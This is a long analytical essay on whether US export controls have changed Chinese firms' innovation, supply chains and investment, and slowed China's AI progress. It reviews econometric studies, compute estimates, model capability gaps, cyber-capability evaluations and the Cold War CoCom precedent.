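Huawei's spending on research and development rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before BIS put it on the Entity List, to 161.5 billion (about $24 billion) in 2022. That was growth of 12% a year, down from 19% a year between 2015 and 2018, according to figures in Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025). Huawei's accounts can't show whether the US controls pushed it to invent more for itself, because they don't include what it would have spent without them.

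Economists deal with this problem by comparing many firms or industries that an export control affected with similar ones that it didn't. Their studies provide good evidence that Chinese firms switched from American suppliers to others, weaker evidence that they did more research of their own, and almost no evidence that they turned to takeovers.

### How the comparison works

The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

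effect = change in affected firms − change in unaffected firms

Suppose that each affected firm filed 10 patents a year before an export control and 16 afterwards, while each unaffected firm went from 8 to 12. The affected firms gained 6 and the others gained 4, so the estimated effect of the control is 2 extra patents a year per firm. The estimate treats the 4 as the increase affected firms would have had anyway, for instance because Chinese firms were patenting more every year.

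The two groups can start at different levels, but the comparison is valid only if they would have changed in parallel without the export controls. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the controls, but not whether they would have continued to. This is a particular problem for the Entity List because BIS tends to pick companies that are already good at technology, and these might have pulled ahead of other firms anyway.

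### What Chinese firms did after the 2007 rule

An older control provides a cleaner comparison. In June 2007 BIS began requiring an export licence for certain civilian goods if the seller knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods. BIS dropped 18 of them after public objections and a review.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported the controlled goods with manufacturers that had imported only the dropped ones. The data run from 2000 to 2013. The changes below are relative to the comparison firms:

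| Outcome | Change after 2007 |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from the whole world | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

Imports from all countries fell by more than half, though less than imports from the United States, so firms couldn't simply buy the same goods in Europe or Japan. Some may have bought them from a Chinese trading company instead, in which case customs records would show a fall in the firm's imports even though it was still using the goods.

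The affected firms also did more research, and not only to replace the imports they had lost. Their patent applications rose by 65.1% in technologies related to the controlled goods and by 41.6% in others. Private firms accounted for most of the increase. But sales fell slightly, so the extra research hadn't fully made up for the lost imports by 2013.

The patent result is firmer than the spending result. When the researchers matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the rise in patenting remained clear, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because BIS chose which goods to drop partly by their military usefulness and by how easily China could get them elsewhere. Firms that imported those goods may therefore have differed from the others in ways that matter for research.

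The most dramatic figure is a 361% rise in patent applications in related technologies by Chinese companies that sold the controlled goods to affected firms. That is an extra 0.07 applications per supplier per year, from about one for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. The researchers had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, the earliest available. A firm that started supplying these goods because it had learned to make them after 2007 would therefore count as a supplier throughout, which could exaggerate the effect.

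This is the best statistical evidence that a US control moved Chinese firms from buying technology toward developing it. It doesn't show that they turned to reverse-engineering, because a patent is supposed to cover something new, and an exact copy of a foreign machine isn't new. Liu and colleagues found that the number of applications that Chinese examiners later granted also increased, which suggests that the extra applications weren't mostly copies. None of the studies measures copying directly.

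### Conflicting results for the Entity List

Studies of the Entity List disagree about whether it makes Chinese firms more or less inventive. *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, finds that it makes them less inventive. Firms that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 later filed 9.9% fewer patents than similar unlisted firms. The gap was 14.0% after adjusting for patent quality, measured by how often later patents cited each patent.

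In a very preliminary draft, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) find the opposite. Chinese firms on the Entity List filed more patents and raised their research spending by 195 million to 248 million yuan a year, depending on the method. That would be a large increase, since these firms spent an average of 684 million yuan a year.

Hayakawa and Yang find no change in research spending. They review three other studies that report more research at listed firms, but two of those studies relied mostly on data from before 2018, when BIS used the list much less. The studies often measured research as a share of a firm's total assets, and Hayakawa and Yang point out that this share can rise because the firm has shrunk. If a firm spends 5 million yuan on research and its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, the share rises from 5% to 5.3% without any extra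 research. They estimate that assets fell by about 6%, though a second method did not confirm this.

| Study | Firms | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, on the 2007 rule | Manufacturers importing the goods | 2000–2013 | More research and patents |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms that patent regularly | 2006–2021 | Fewer and weaker patents |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded firms | 2015–2022 | No change in research spending |
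| Liu and colleagues, on the Entity List | Publicly traded firms | Up to 2023 | More research and patents |

### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because the controls took away different things. The 2007 rule stopped certain goods, which gave firms that couldn't buy them a reason to develop their own. The Entity List can also end joint work with Americans. In the World Bank study, the entire fall in patents came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Firms without such partners filed more patents after BIS listed them, much as the importers did after 2007. Controls may therefore encourage research when they cut a firm off from a supplier but hold it back when they also end a research partnership.

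The first version of the World Bank study also found that the firms replaced some American partners with inventors in Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies. The revised version, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025), no longer finds a clear shift of this kind. Both versions find that the most inventive firms lost less than others, though their international patenting fell about as much as other firms' did.

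The length of time each study covers also matters. The importers had six years to respond to the 2007 rule. The World Bank's patent database dates from spring 2022, and patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so a firm that BIS listed in 2019 has only a year or so of complete data afterwards. A new research programme could easily take longer than that to produce patents, while the effect of cancelling a joint project would appear in the data sooner.

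The two studies of publicly traded firms disagree about research spending even though they cover many of the same companies. One possible reason is that Hayakawa and Yang measure changes in percentages, while the Ripple Effect study measures them in yuan. Firms on the Entity List spent an average of 684 million yuan a year, and other firms spent 199 million. If both groups raised their spending by 30%, the firms on the list would add 205 million and the others 60 million. A comparison in yuan would then show a gap of 145 million even if the list had no effect, unless other adjustments removed it.

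The Ripple Effect study's patent results have a similar weakness. Firms on the Entity List averaged 32 patent applications a year, and other firms averaged 16. The study's patent estimates allow for a firm's industry and some of its characteristics, but they don't compare each firm with its own past. Some of the apparent effect could therefore be due to BIS listing firms that were already inventive. The World Bank study does compare firms with their own past, so the fall in patents it finds is more convincing than the rise the Ripple Effect study finds.

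Chinese state support also hides some of the damage. Hayakawa and Yang estimate that government subsidies to firms rose by about 23% in the year BIS listed them. The increase was clear for firms facing a presumption of denial, while firms eligible for case-by-case approval built up inventories instead. When a firm uses government money to keep its research budget steady, the loss falls on Chinese taxpayers and doesn't appear in the research figures.

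Firms can also move research to where these studies don't measure it. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) cites work by He and Lyu, who found that when BIS lists one company in a business group, the group's other companies become more inventive. If a group moves its engineers to an unlisted sister company, the listed company's patents fall even though the group may be inventing as much as before.

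### How much the firms shrank

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, used financial data from 2012 to 2024 on both private and publicly traded Chinese firms. After BIS put a firm on the Entity List, its revenue fell by 58%, its employment by 33% and its assets by 36% compared with other firms, and most of the effects lasted. But the firms' ability to pay their debts didn't change significantly, so the listing made them smaller without usually driving them out of business.

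The fall in assets is six times as large as the one Hayakawa and Yang found. Private firms may explain some of the difference, because many are smaller than publicly traded ones and probably get less help from the state. The MITRE data also cover firms for longer. The figures may still overstate the loss to China's technology industry. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't systematically see whether listed firms set up related companies to continue the work. When Huawei sold Honor, for example, Huawei's revenue fell, but Honor went on making phones.

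### Who gained and who lost sales

Export controls have most clearly changed whom Chinese firms buy from. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traced supply relationships between American and Chinese companies. After BIS restricted a Chinese firm, its American suppliers became more likely to stop dealing with it and with other Chinese customers, probably because they feared that unlisted firms would pass their goods on to restricted ones. The restricted firms found new suppliers in China, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more.

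The American suppliers afterwards had lower revenue and profits, employed fewer people and borrowed less from banks. Within three years, they showed no sign of having replaced their lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. Their share prices fell by about 2.5% more than the market would explain, so investors seem to have expected trouble. That fall took $857 million off the average supplier's value and $130 billion off the total. These figures work out to about 150 suppliers with an average value of some $34 billion, so the companies were mostly very large.

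The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, not in their sales, and investors can be wrong. The Ripple Effect study by Liu and colleagues gives a similar estimate, with a fall of 2.7% for American suppliers and a rise of about 3.5% for Chinese ones. But the two estimates aren't fully independent, because both depend heavily on Huawei's listing in May 2019, which affected far more American suppliers than any other listing. The United States also raised tariffs on Chinese goods that month, but Crosignani and colleagues compare suppliers with similar American firms in the same industry that also sold to China, which should remove most of the tariffs' effect.

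The evidence is less clear on whether the Chinese suppliers that gained customers also became more inventive. The abstract of the Ripple Effect study reports that they did, but its detailed results show that direct suppliers of listed firms filed fewer patents. Other firms in the suppliers' industries filed about 17% more under one statistical model and 53% more under another. The World Bank study finds that patents rose modestly in the technologies that sanctioned fields draw on and fell in those that build on the sanctioned fields. Together with the study of the 2007 rule, these findings suggest that controls encourage research among firms that could supply the missing parts, though not necessarily among existing suppliers.

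### Did Chinese firms turn to takeovers?

Chinese firms' investment abroad rose in the industries that the export controls hit. The controls could have caused this by pushing firms toward takeovers, but the rise seems to have had another cause.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *How Export Controls Reshape China's Outward FDI*, treated Chinese investment in each industry in each country, such as electronic components in Vietnam, as one case. They compared how investment changed in industries after any government first restricted exports to China with how it changed in industries that no government restricted. Where Chinese firms were already investing, the value of their investment rose by about 120%. This estimate is based on only 229 affected cases, and the usual margin of error puts the rise between 32% and 268%.

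Overall, Chinese firms did not enter new industries abroad more often, but they did in the ten ASEAN countries of south-east Asia, where the chance of Chinese investment in an affected industry rose from about 4% to 7%. It rose from about 5% to 8% in Vietnam, Poland, Mexico, Morocco and Indonesia, which the study calls "connector" economies because they are thought to have gained from the split between China and the West. These are relative increases of 60% to 80%, but Chinese investment was still absent in more than nine cases out of ten. In one of the study's checks, the ASEAN effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

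Trade data suggest that the investors were moving production to the host countries. In industries that received Chinese investment, these countries' imports from China of the inputs that matter most for production were about 76% higher on the study's index. The countries didn't export more of these goods to the United States, as they would have if Chinese firms had only been sending products through them to avoid tariffs. Moving production in this way takes Chinese equipment and know-how abroad, unlike a takeover meant to acquire technology, which would bring know-how to China.

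A factory abroad could still help a Chinese firm get foreign inputs that it can't import into China. If so, the host country should also import more of these inputs from countries other than China. But total imports of these inputs, including those from China, hardly changed across all the host countries together. They rose in south-east Asia and the connector economies, but by much less than imports from China.

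Liu and Lu's study can't settle the question about takeovers because it has no separate estimate for them. They label their main results as "greenfield" investment, which means building new plants, but their description of the data doesn't mention removing takeovers. Takeovers may therefore be excluded altogether or make up an unknown part of the increase. The increase in countries where Chinese firms were already present fits the expansion of existing plants better than a search for new companies to buy, but a firm can also buy a second company in a country where it already owns one.

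The chip controls also play only a small part in these results. The study counts restrictions by any country, and its list of strategic industries includes cars, batteries and household appliances. It dates each industry from its first restriction, so the October 2022 rules don't count as a new event for industries that were already restricted. Governments first restricted 180 industries in 2018 or later, but only 32 of those in 2021 or later.

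A proper test would need a list of attempted takeovers by industry and date, including those that governments blocked or buyers abandoned. Counting only completed deals would be misleading, because stricter investment screening could have stopped firms that were trying harder to buy. The main wave of chip takeovers came before the broad controls, so there is little reason to expect such a test to support the claim.

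### Payments for technology licences

Statistics on technology licences are even less precise. China's balance of payments records what companies in China pay foreigners to use intellectual property. These payments rose from about $29 billion in 2017 to about $47 billion in 2021, then fell to about $44 billion in 2022. Chinese companies didn't stop licensing foreign technology after the first Entity List cases.

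But the total covers every industry and includes trademarks and franchise fees as well as patents and designs. It also includes payments by Chinese subsidiaries to their foreign parent companies. A rise in fast-food franchise fees could therefore offset a fall in payments for processor designs. AMD's $293 million fee from its Hygon deal would be less than 1% of the payments in 2022. To see whether controls stopped chipmakers from getting technology through licences, researchers would need payments by industry and type of licence, along with data on the licences that American companies refused to grant.

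### Why this says little about AI chips

Studies of the Entity List can compare listed firms with unlisted ones. The controls of October 2022 applied to all of China at once, so researchers have no comparison group of Chinese companies that could still freely import chips such as the H100. They could compare Chinese firms that needed such chips with firms that didn't, but an AI laboratory and a washing-machine maker would probably have developed differently even without the controls.

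Many of the companies that matter most are also missing from the samples. Huawei has never sold shares on a stock exchange, so studies of publicly traded firms leave it out. Hygon listed near the end of the period the data cover, and CXMT listed after that period. Even a complete sample would contain only a handful of firms that make advanced processors or memory. We can't learn how SMIC responded to losing access to EUV machines from an average across hundreds of companies that make cameras, drones and software.

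Patents and research budgets also don't measure whether a factory can make working chips. CXMT could file hundreds of patents on high-bandwidth memory while most of its stacks still failed. The importers of 2007 spent more on research partly because they could no longer buy what they needed, so a bigger budget can reflect difficulty as well as progress.

To measure delay, researchers would need to know when companies reached particular goals, such as the first 7 nm processor or the first reliable HBM3E, and estimate when they would have reached them without controls. They could start by comparing the gap between CXMT and SK Hynix before and after December 2024. But SK Hynix's progress also depends on demand for AI chips, which has surged since then, and a comparison of two companies can't separate the effect of that demand from the effect of the controls.

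## Whether the controls have slowed China's AI

Export controls that slow a country's chipmakers may not slow its AI models, and may have little effect on its armed forces even if they slow both. China's advanced chipmakers are years behind the leaders, and Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but the best Chinese AI models trail American ones by only months. There is very little public evidence about how the controls have affected military use.

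### Chipmaking

Huawei's AI chips still use 5 to 7 nm class processes, while Apple was selling phones with TSMC's 7 nm chips in 2018. Tao reports that SMIC could make about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in September 2026, about 10% more than a year earlier. Most of that capacity is for simpler chips. The 60,000 advanced 12-inch wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected for 2026 would be about an eighth of the total in eight-inch equivalents.

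Chinese chipmaking can improve quickly and still leave Huawei far behind. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. For 2028 that gives:

11 × 9 = 99

Huawei would then produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, even though its supply of memory had grown more than six times as fast.

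### Computing power

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, and that their share was falling. The first estimate counts chips by the country where they end up, and the second by who bought them. Neither counts chips that a Chinese company rents from a foreign owner in Malaysia toward China's share.

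Smuggling is the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100) into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which leaves roughly 1.3 million from other sources. If that remainder is right, the smuggled share could range from under a fifth to more than half. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

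Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and other evidence that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100 chips and will have the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger has now.

Horinger is still big enough to train a strong model. Running at 40% of its peak for 90 days, it could do about 250 trillion trillion operations, nearly four times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in August 2025. That would require tens of thousands of Ascends to work together reliably on one training run, which DeepSeek failed to achieve on a smaller scale. The chips would also have to be free of other work for those three months.

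### The gap between the best models

Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of what AI models can do. From 2023 to the end of 2025, an American model always ranked first, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

Other estimates cover narrower comparisons or rely on judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best of these models are mostly Chinese. Chris McGuire, a specialist in technology and China, gave his overall view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha relayed two more opinions from the American press, one from the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica and one from an unnamed Anthropic executive.

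| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Recent Chinese open-weight models and closed models, at hacking | 4–7 months |
| McGuire | China and the United States, July 2026 | 6–8 months |
| Stoica | Open-weight and leading models, July 2026 | 2–3 months |
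| Anthropic executive | Chinese models and Claude, July 2026 | 6–12 months |

Stoica was reacting to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released. The Anthropic executive had a commercial reason to make the lead sound long.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure China's lag. Suppose that American models scored 142 on 1 January and 148 on 1 June, and a Chinese model scores 145 on 1 September. The lag is eight months if measured from the American model just below it, but three months if measured from the one just above it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and compare the lines, which would give a lag of about five and a half months here.

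The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's best model of July 2025 a score of 145.3, plus or minus about three points. The top American score was rising by about a point a month at the time, so the margin alone equals about three months of American progress in either direction.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford's figure for the gap as 2.7%. But a small percentage gap can still mean a long delay. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Alibaba's Qwen3-Max by 6% at the end of 2025. That lead was almost nine points, or most of a year's progress at the 2025 rate.

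The lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. The four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 corresponds to eight points on the index, close to the gap between those two models at the end of 2025. If American models are now improving faster, they need fewer months to build the same lead. The shorter lag in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Chinese laboratories are catching up.

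All these gaps are small compared with the gap in computing power. In July 2025 the American company xAI released Grok 4, which scored about two points more than the Alibaba model released that month. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for its model. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and OpenAI seems to have scored higher soon afterwards with far less computing power than xAI. Even so, a laboratory's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to how good its best model is, partly because of distillation.

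### What the laboratories expect

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money had never been one. At an event in Beijing in early 2026, several leading Chinese AI researchers said China was still clearly behind in developing the most advanced models, according to Guancha.

The most specific evidence of delay came after the United States restricted rented chips in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed the model, and the new rule could postpone its release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which normally releases a major model every six months, expects to take a year or longer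 if it loses all its computing power abroad.

These details come from unnamed people, and AI companies often miss release dates for other reasons. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

Releasing models less often would leave a laboratory further behind on average, even if each new model were as competitive at release as the last. Suppose every new Moonshot model starts four months behind the best American one. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the gap grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. If it releases one a year, the gap grows to 16 months and averages ten. China's overall gap would widen by less, because other Chinese laboratories would release models in between.

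Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months, which would be only slightly wider than McGuire's estimate for July. Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Tao interviewed, expects the gap to last "for quite some time", but thinks China could match or beat the United States at making AI cheap and widely available.

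The forecasts could be too pessimistic if Chinese laboratories learn to train large models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China examines the plausibility of this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, mostly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. They can use Chinese chips if they have to, but at a higher cost.

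### What a military needs

Many military uses of AI don't need advanced chips. A drone that recognises vehicles can use a small image-recognition network that takes about 8 billion operations per picture. At 30 pictures a second, it needs 0.24 trillion operations a second, less than a six-hundredth of what an H20 can do. Chinese factories have for years been able to make chips fast enough for this.

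Analysing intelligence reports with a language model takes a lot of computing power, but China's armed forces can get chips before commercial users, so a shortage would affect commercial users first. If the armed forces needed 5,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, they would take about 0.3% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026. The country's total computing power could limit the armed forces too if they began to use very large numbers of AI agents.

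Hacking probably depends more on having the best model. The American and British governments tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to between step 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two best models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven.

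An attacker with enough computing power can make up for some of that difference by trying again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

That is about as good as a single attempt with one of the best models. Each attempt used at most 100 million tokens, so ten would cost up to about $3,000 at the K3 price McGuire quotes, $3 per million tokens. But the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company might notice the first failed attack and block the rest.

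Repetition would help less on the other test, which measured how far models could exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. The controls may therefore have limited China's hacking more than its drones. But K3 was only about six months behind on these tests, according to McGuire, and a delay that short matters little for weapons that take years to develop.

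### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the hardest part of AI for China to replace. McGuire accepts that the United States probably can't stop distillation completely, but he wants to make everything else about training and running a model as hard as possible, mainly by denying Chinese companies American computing power. He thinks China has kept up by becoming more dependent on American technology. The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

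The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the shortage will get worse because China's demand for computing power is growing exponentially. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's, which looks exaggerated. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be almost 4% of Nvidia's, and a hundred times that would be almost four times Nvidia's output that year. But a tenfold rise would still leave Huawei at less than 40%, so the paper's basic point is sound.

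A seven-month lead might grow if the United States can use its best models to build better ones faster than China can. Otherwise China gets the same abilities seven months later, and the United States has gained little unless it uses the time well, for example by defending its networks against those abilities.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Critics reply that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to prevent. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* grants that the controls "briefly set back" Chinese chip development, but argues that China has responded with a huge effort to do without Western technology. That effort could produce better chips than the current ones. Even chips that are "nearly as good" would earn Chinese companies money for further research, while American and allied suppliers would lose sales that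 fund their own research.

The Chinese government's policy of replacing imports began long before the controls, so the controls can't have caused it. The *Made in China 2025* plan, published in May 2015, aimed for 70% of core components and materials to be Chinese by 2025. The roadmap for lithography machines followed that September.

But Chinese customers often ignored the policy while they could buy better products abroad. AI companies ordered chips from Nvidia, and as late as 2023 most of the chipmaking equipment sold in China was foreign. CSIS says that until recently the government put most of its money into factories because it assumed China would keep its access to Western technology.

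After losing that access, Huawei began to build its own chip plants, and CSIS reports that its Pura 70 phones contain 33 Chinese components and five foreign ones. The studies of many firms also found that restricted companies turned to Chinese suppliers. When Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026, the Chinese analyst Ma Jihua told Tao that companies planning to run their models on them would have to change their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Beijing has also pressed companies not to buy from Nvidia, so the controls are not the only cause of this shift.

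The evidence therefore supports the critics in part, because the controls gave Chinese suppliers customers that the government's plans had failed to provide. CSIS's argument about new kinds of chip is less convincing. It cites a Peking University transistor that its inventors say could run 40% faster than TSMC's 3 nm ones, but making one good transistor in a laboratory is far from making an AI chip, which needs tens of billions of working transistors.

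Even if the controls lead China to make good chips sooner, they don't necessarily give it more AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that China would make first-rate AI chips by 2035 with the controls and by 2045 without them. Until 2035, its laboratories have to use worse chips than they could have bought. After 2035, they have good Chinese chips instead of good American ones, which doesn't obviously make their models better. China gains most from the earlier date if the United States would have cut off its supply later anyway, perhaps during a war over Taiwan. Even then, without the controls, China would have entered the war with a large stock of Nvidia chips.

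### Do the controls leak too much to matter?

Other critics think Chinese companies get around the controls too easily. The evidence includes the smuggled and rented chips, and a gap in the trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two countries' customs records often differ for reasons other than smuggling. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could also weaken the controls.

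If enough restricted products reached China to make the controls meaningless, Chinese companies would have little reason to switch to worse Chinese-made alternatives. The arguments that the controls leak and that they backfire therefore weaken each other when applied to the same product, but are easier to combine when applied to different ones. CSIS notes that chips are small and made by the million, so they are easy to smuggle, while chipmaking machines are heavy and difficult to install and maintain. Chips may leak while the lack of foreign machines pushes China to build its own.

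The size of the leaks also depends on how governments respond. The Business Times reported that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7% from the end of October 2026, to $7.19 an hour, and that Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. This suggests that the rule on remote access was not easy to evade.

### The Cold War embargo

The closest precedent is CoCom (1949–1994), an informal group through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Its restrictions covered computers, telecoms equipment, machine tools and other goods with both civilian and military uses.

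*Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, collects the evidence on whether the Cold War technology embargo on the Soviet Union worked. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and only part of that lead was due to the embargo. Shortly afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of computer chips. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

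Some restricted technology also got past the embargo. In 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. The Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviets the milling machines used to make them. Even when the embargo worked, a delay of a few years did not stop the Soviet Union from being a dangerous military rival for four decades.

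China may be harder to hold back than the Soviet Union was. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mostly because its economy was bad at absorbing and spreading the technology it did get, whereas Chinese companies are good at this. CSIS adds that many goods controlled during the Cold War were large and changed slowly, and that American trade with the Soviets was largely in grain. China, by contrast, is part of the supply chains the United States is trying to control, so it can retaliate, as it did over Nexperia.

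The comparison can also make today's controls look weaker than they are. The Soviets could use a smuggled milling machine for years, but an EUV machine would soon need parts and engineers from ASML.

CoCom's history is a warning about how export controls spread. American officials first concentrated on finished products, then moved on to the know-how for making them, which is much harder to define. A 1976 Pentagon report warned that even ordinary commercial computers would prepare Soviet society to use advanced technology. The controls on China have grown similarly, from a few named companies to rented computing power. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that allies will lose patience as the list gets longer, because they have more trade with China to lose and feel less threatened by it.

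### China without the controls

Nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without the controls. Chinese companies might have bought many more chips, spent less on their own research, or invested in something other than AI.

Nvidia's past sales give a rough starting point for estimating the controls' effect. The company told investors in November 2023 that China and a few other restricted countries had regularly provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China alone had kept a fifth of the world's supply of AI chips, it would have about twice the 10% share of computing power that Epoch AI estimates. But American companies have increased their spending greatly since then, and Chinese ones might not have kept up even without the controls. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. That could explain why they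 buy fewer chips, though a shortage of chips could also be one reason they earn so little.

Some findings don't depend on guessing what would have happened without the controls. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine and would have received it if the Dutch government hadn't stopped the sale. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, which is good evidence of unmet demand, although buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need. Smuggling is also evidence, because people wouldn't pay extra and risk prison for Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were as good and as easy to get.

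Z.ai's and Moonshot's release plans are almost as useful, because they show what the companies expected to do before the latest restrictions. Researchers could compare the plans with what the companies release in 2027. They would still have to separate the effects of losing rented chips from those of the defences against distillation, which began to slow Z.ai before the new rule existed.

The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and 2025. The controls can't have delayed Chinese laboratories by more than that so far, unless those laboratories would have overtaken the Americans with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. The delay they caused is probably shorter, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start.
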